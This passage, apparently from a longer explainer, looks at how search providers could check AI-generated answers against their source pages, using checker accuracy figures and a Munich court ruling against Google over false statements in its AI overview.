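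| Share of checked claims that are unsupported | Flags that are right | Passed claims that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

If half of the sentences people complain about lack support, 95% of the checker's flags will be right. But nearly one in ten of the sentences that pass will be unsupported, so the provider should not reject a complaint on the checker's result alone. A person should also read the pages.

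LG München I considered making Google's duty to check depend on notice, and the firm Grünecker thinks this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than attribution. It advises providers to make their outputs traceable to their sources. Without a record of the pages the model received, a provider might compare a sentence in the answer with newer versions of those pages or with different pages.

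Checking one answer does not prevent the next one from repeating the falsehood. In Munich, Google argued that its overview had changed, but the court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that the old statements would return. Volokh recommends blocking after notice, but would require only reasonable steps. A provider could run the comparison on every later answer that mentions both Northgate and a lawsuit, instead of blocking particular words, so that accurate reports still get through.

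If Northgate complains instead that the customer lied about the deposit, the comparison will only confirm that Page A contains the accusation. The provider could ask Northgate for proof of the refund, contact the customer, or attribute the claim while the dispute continues.
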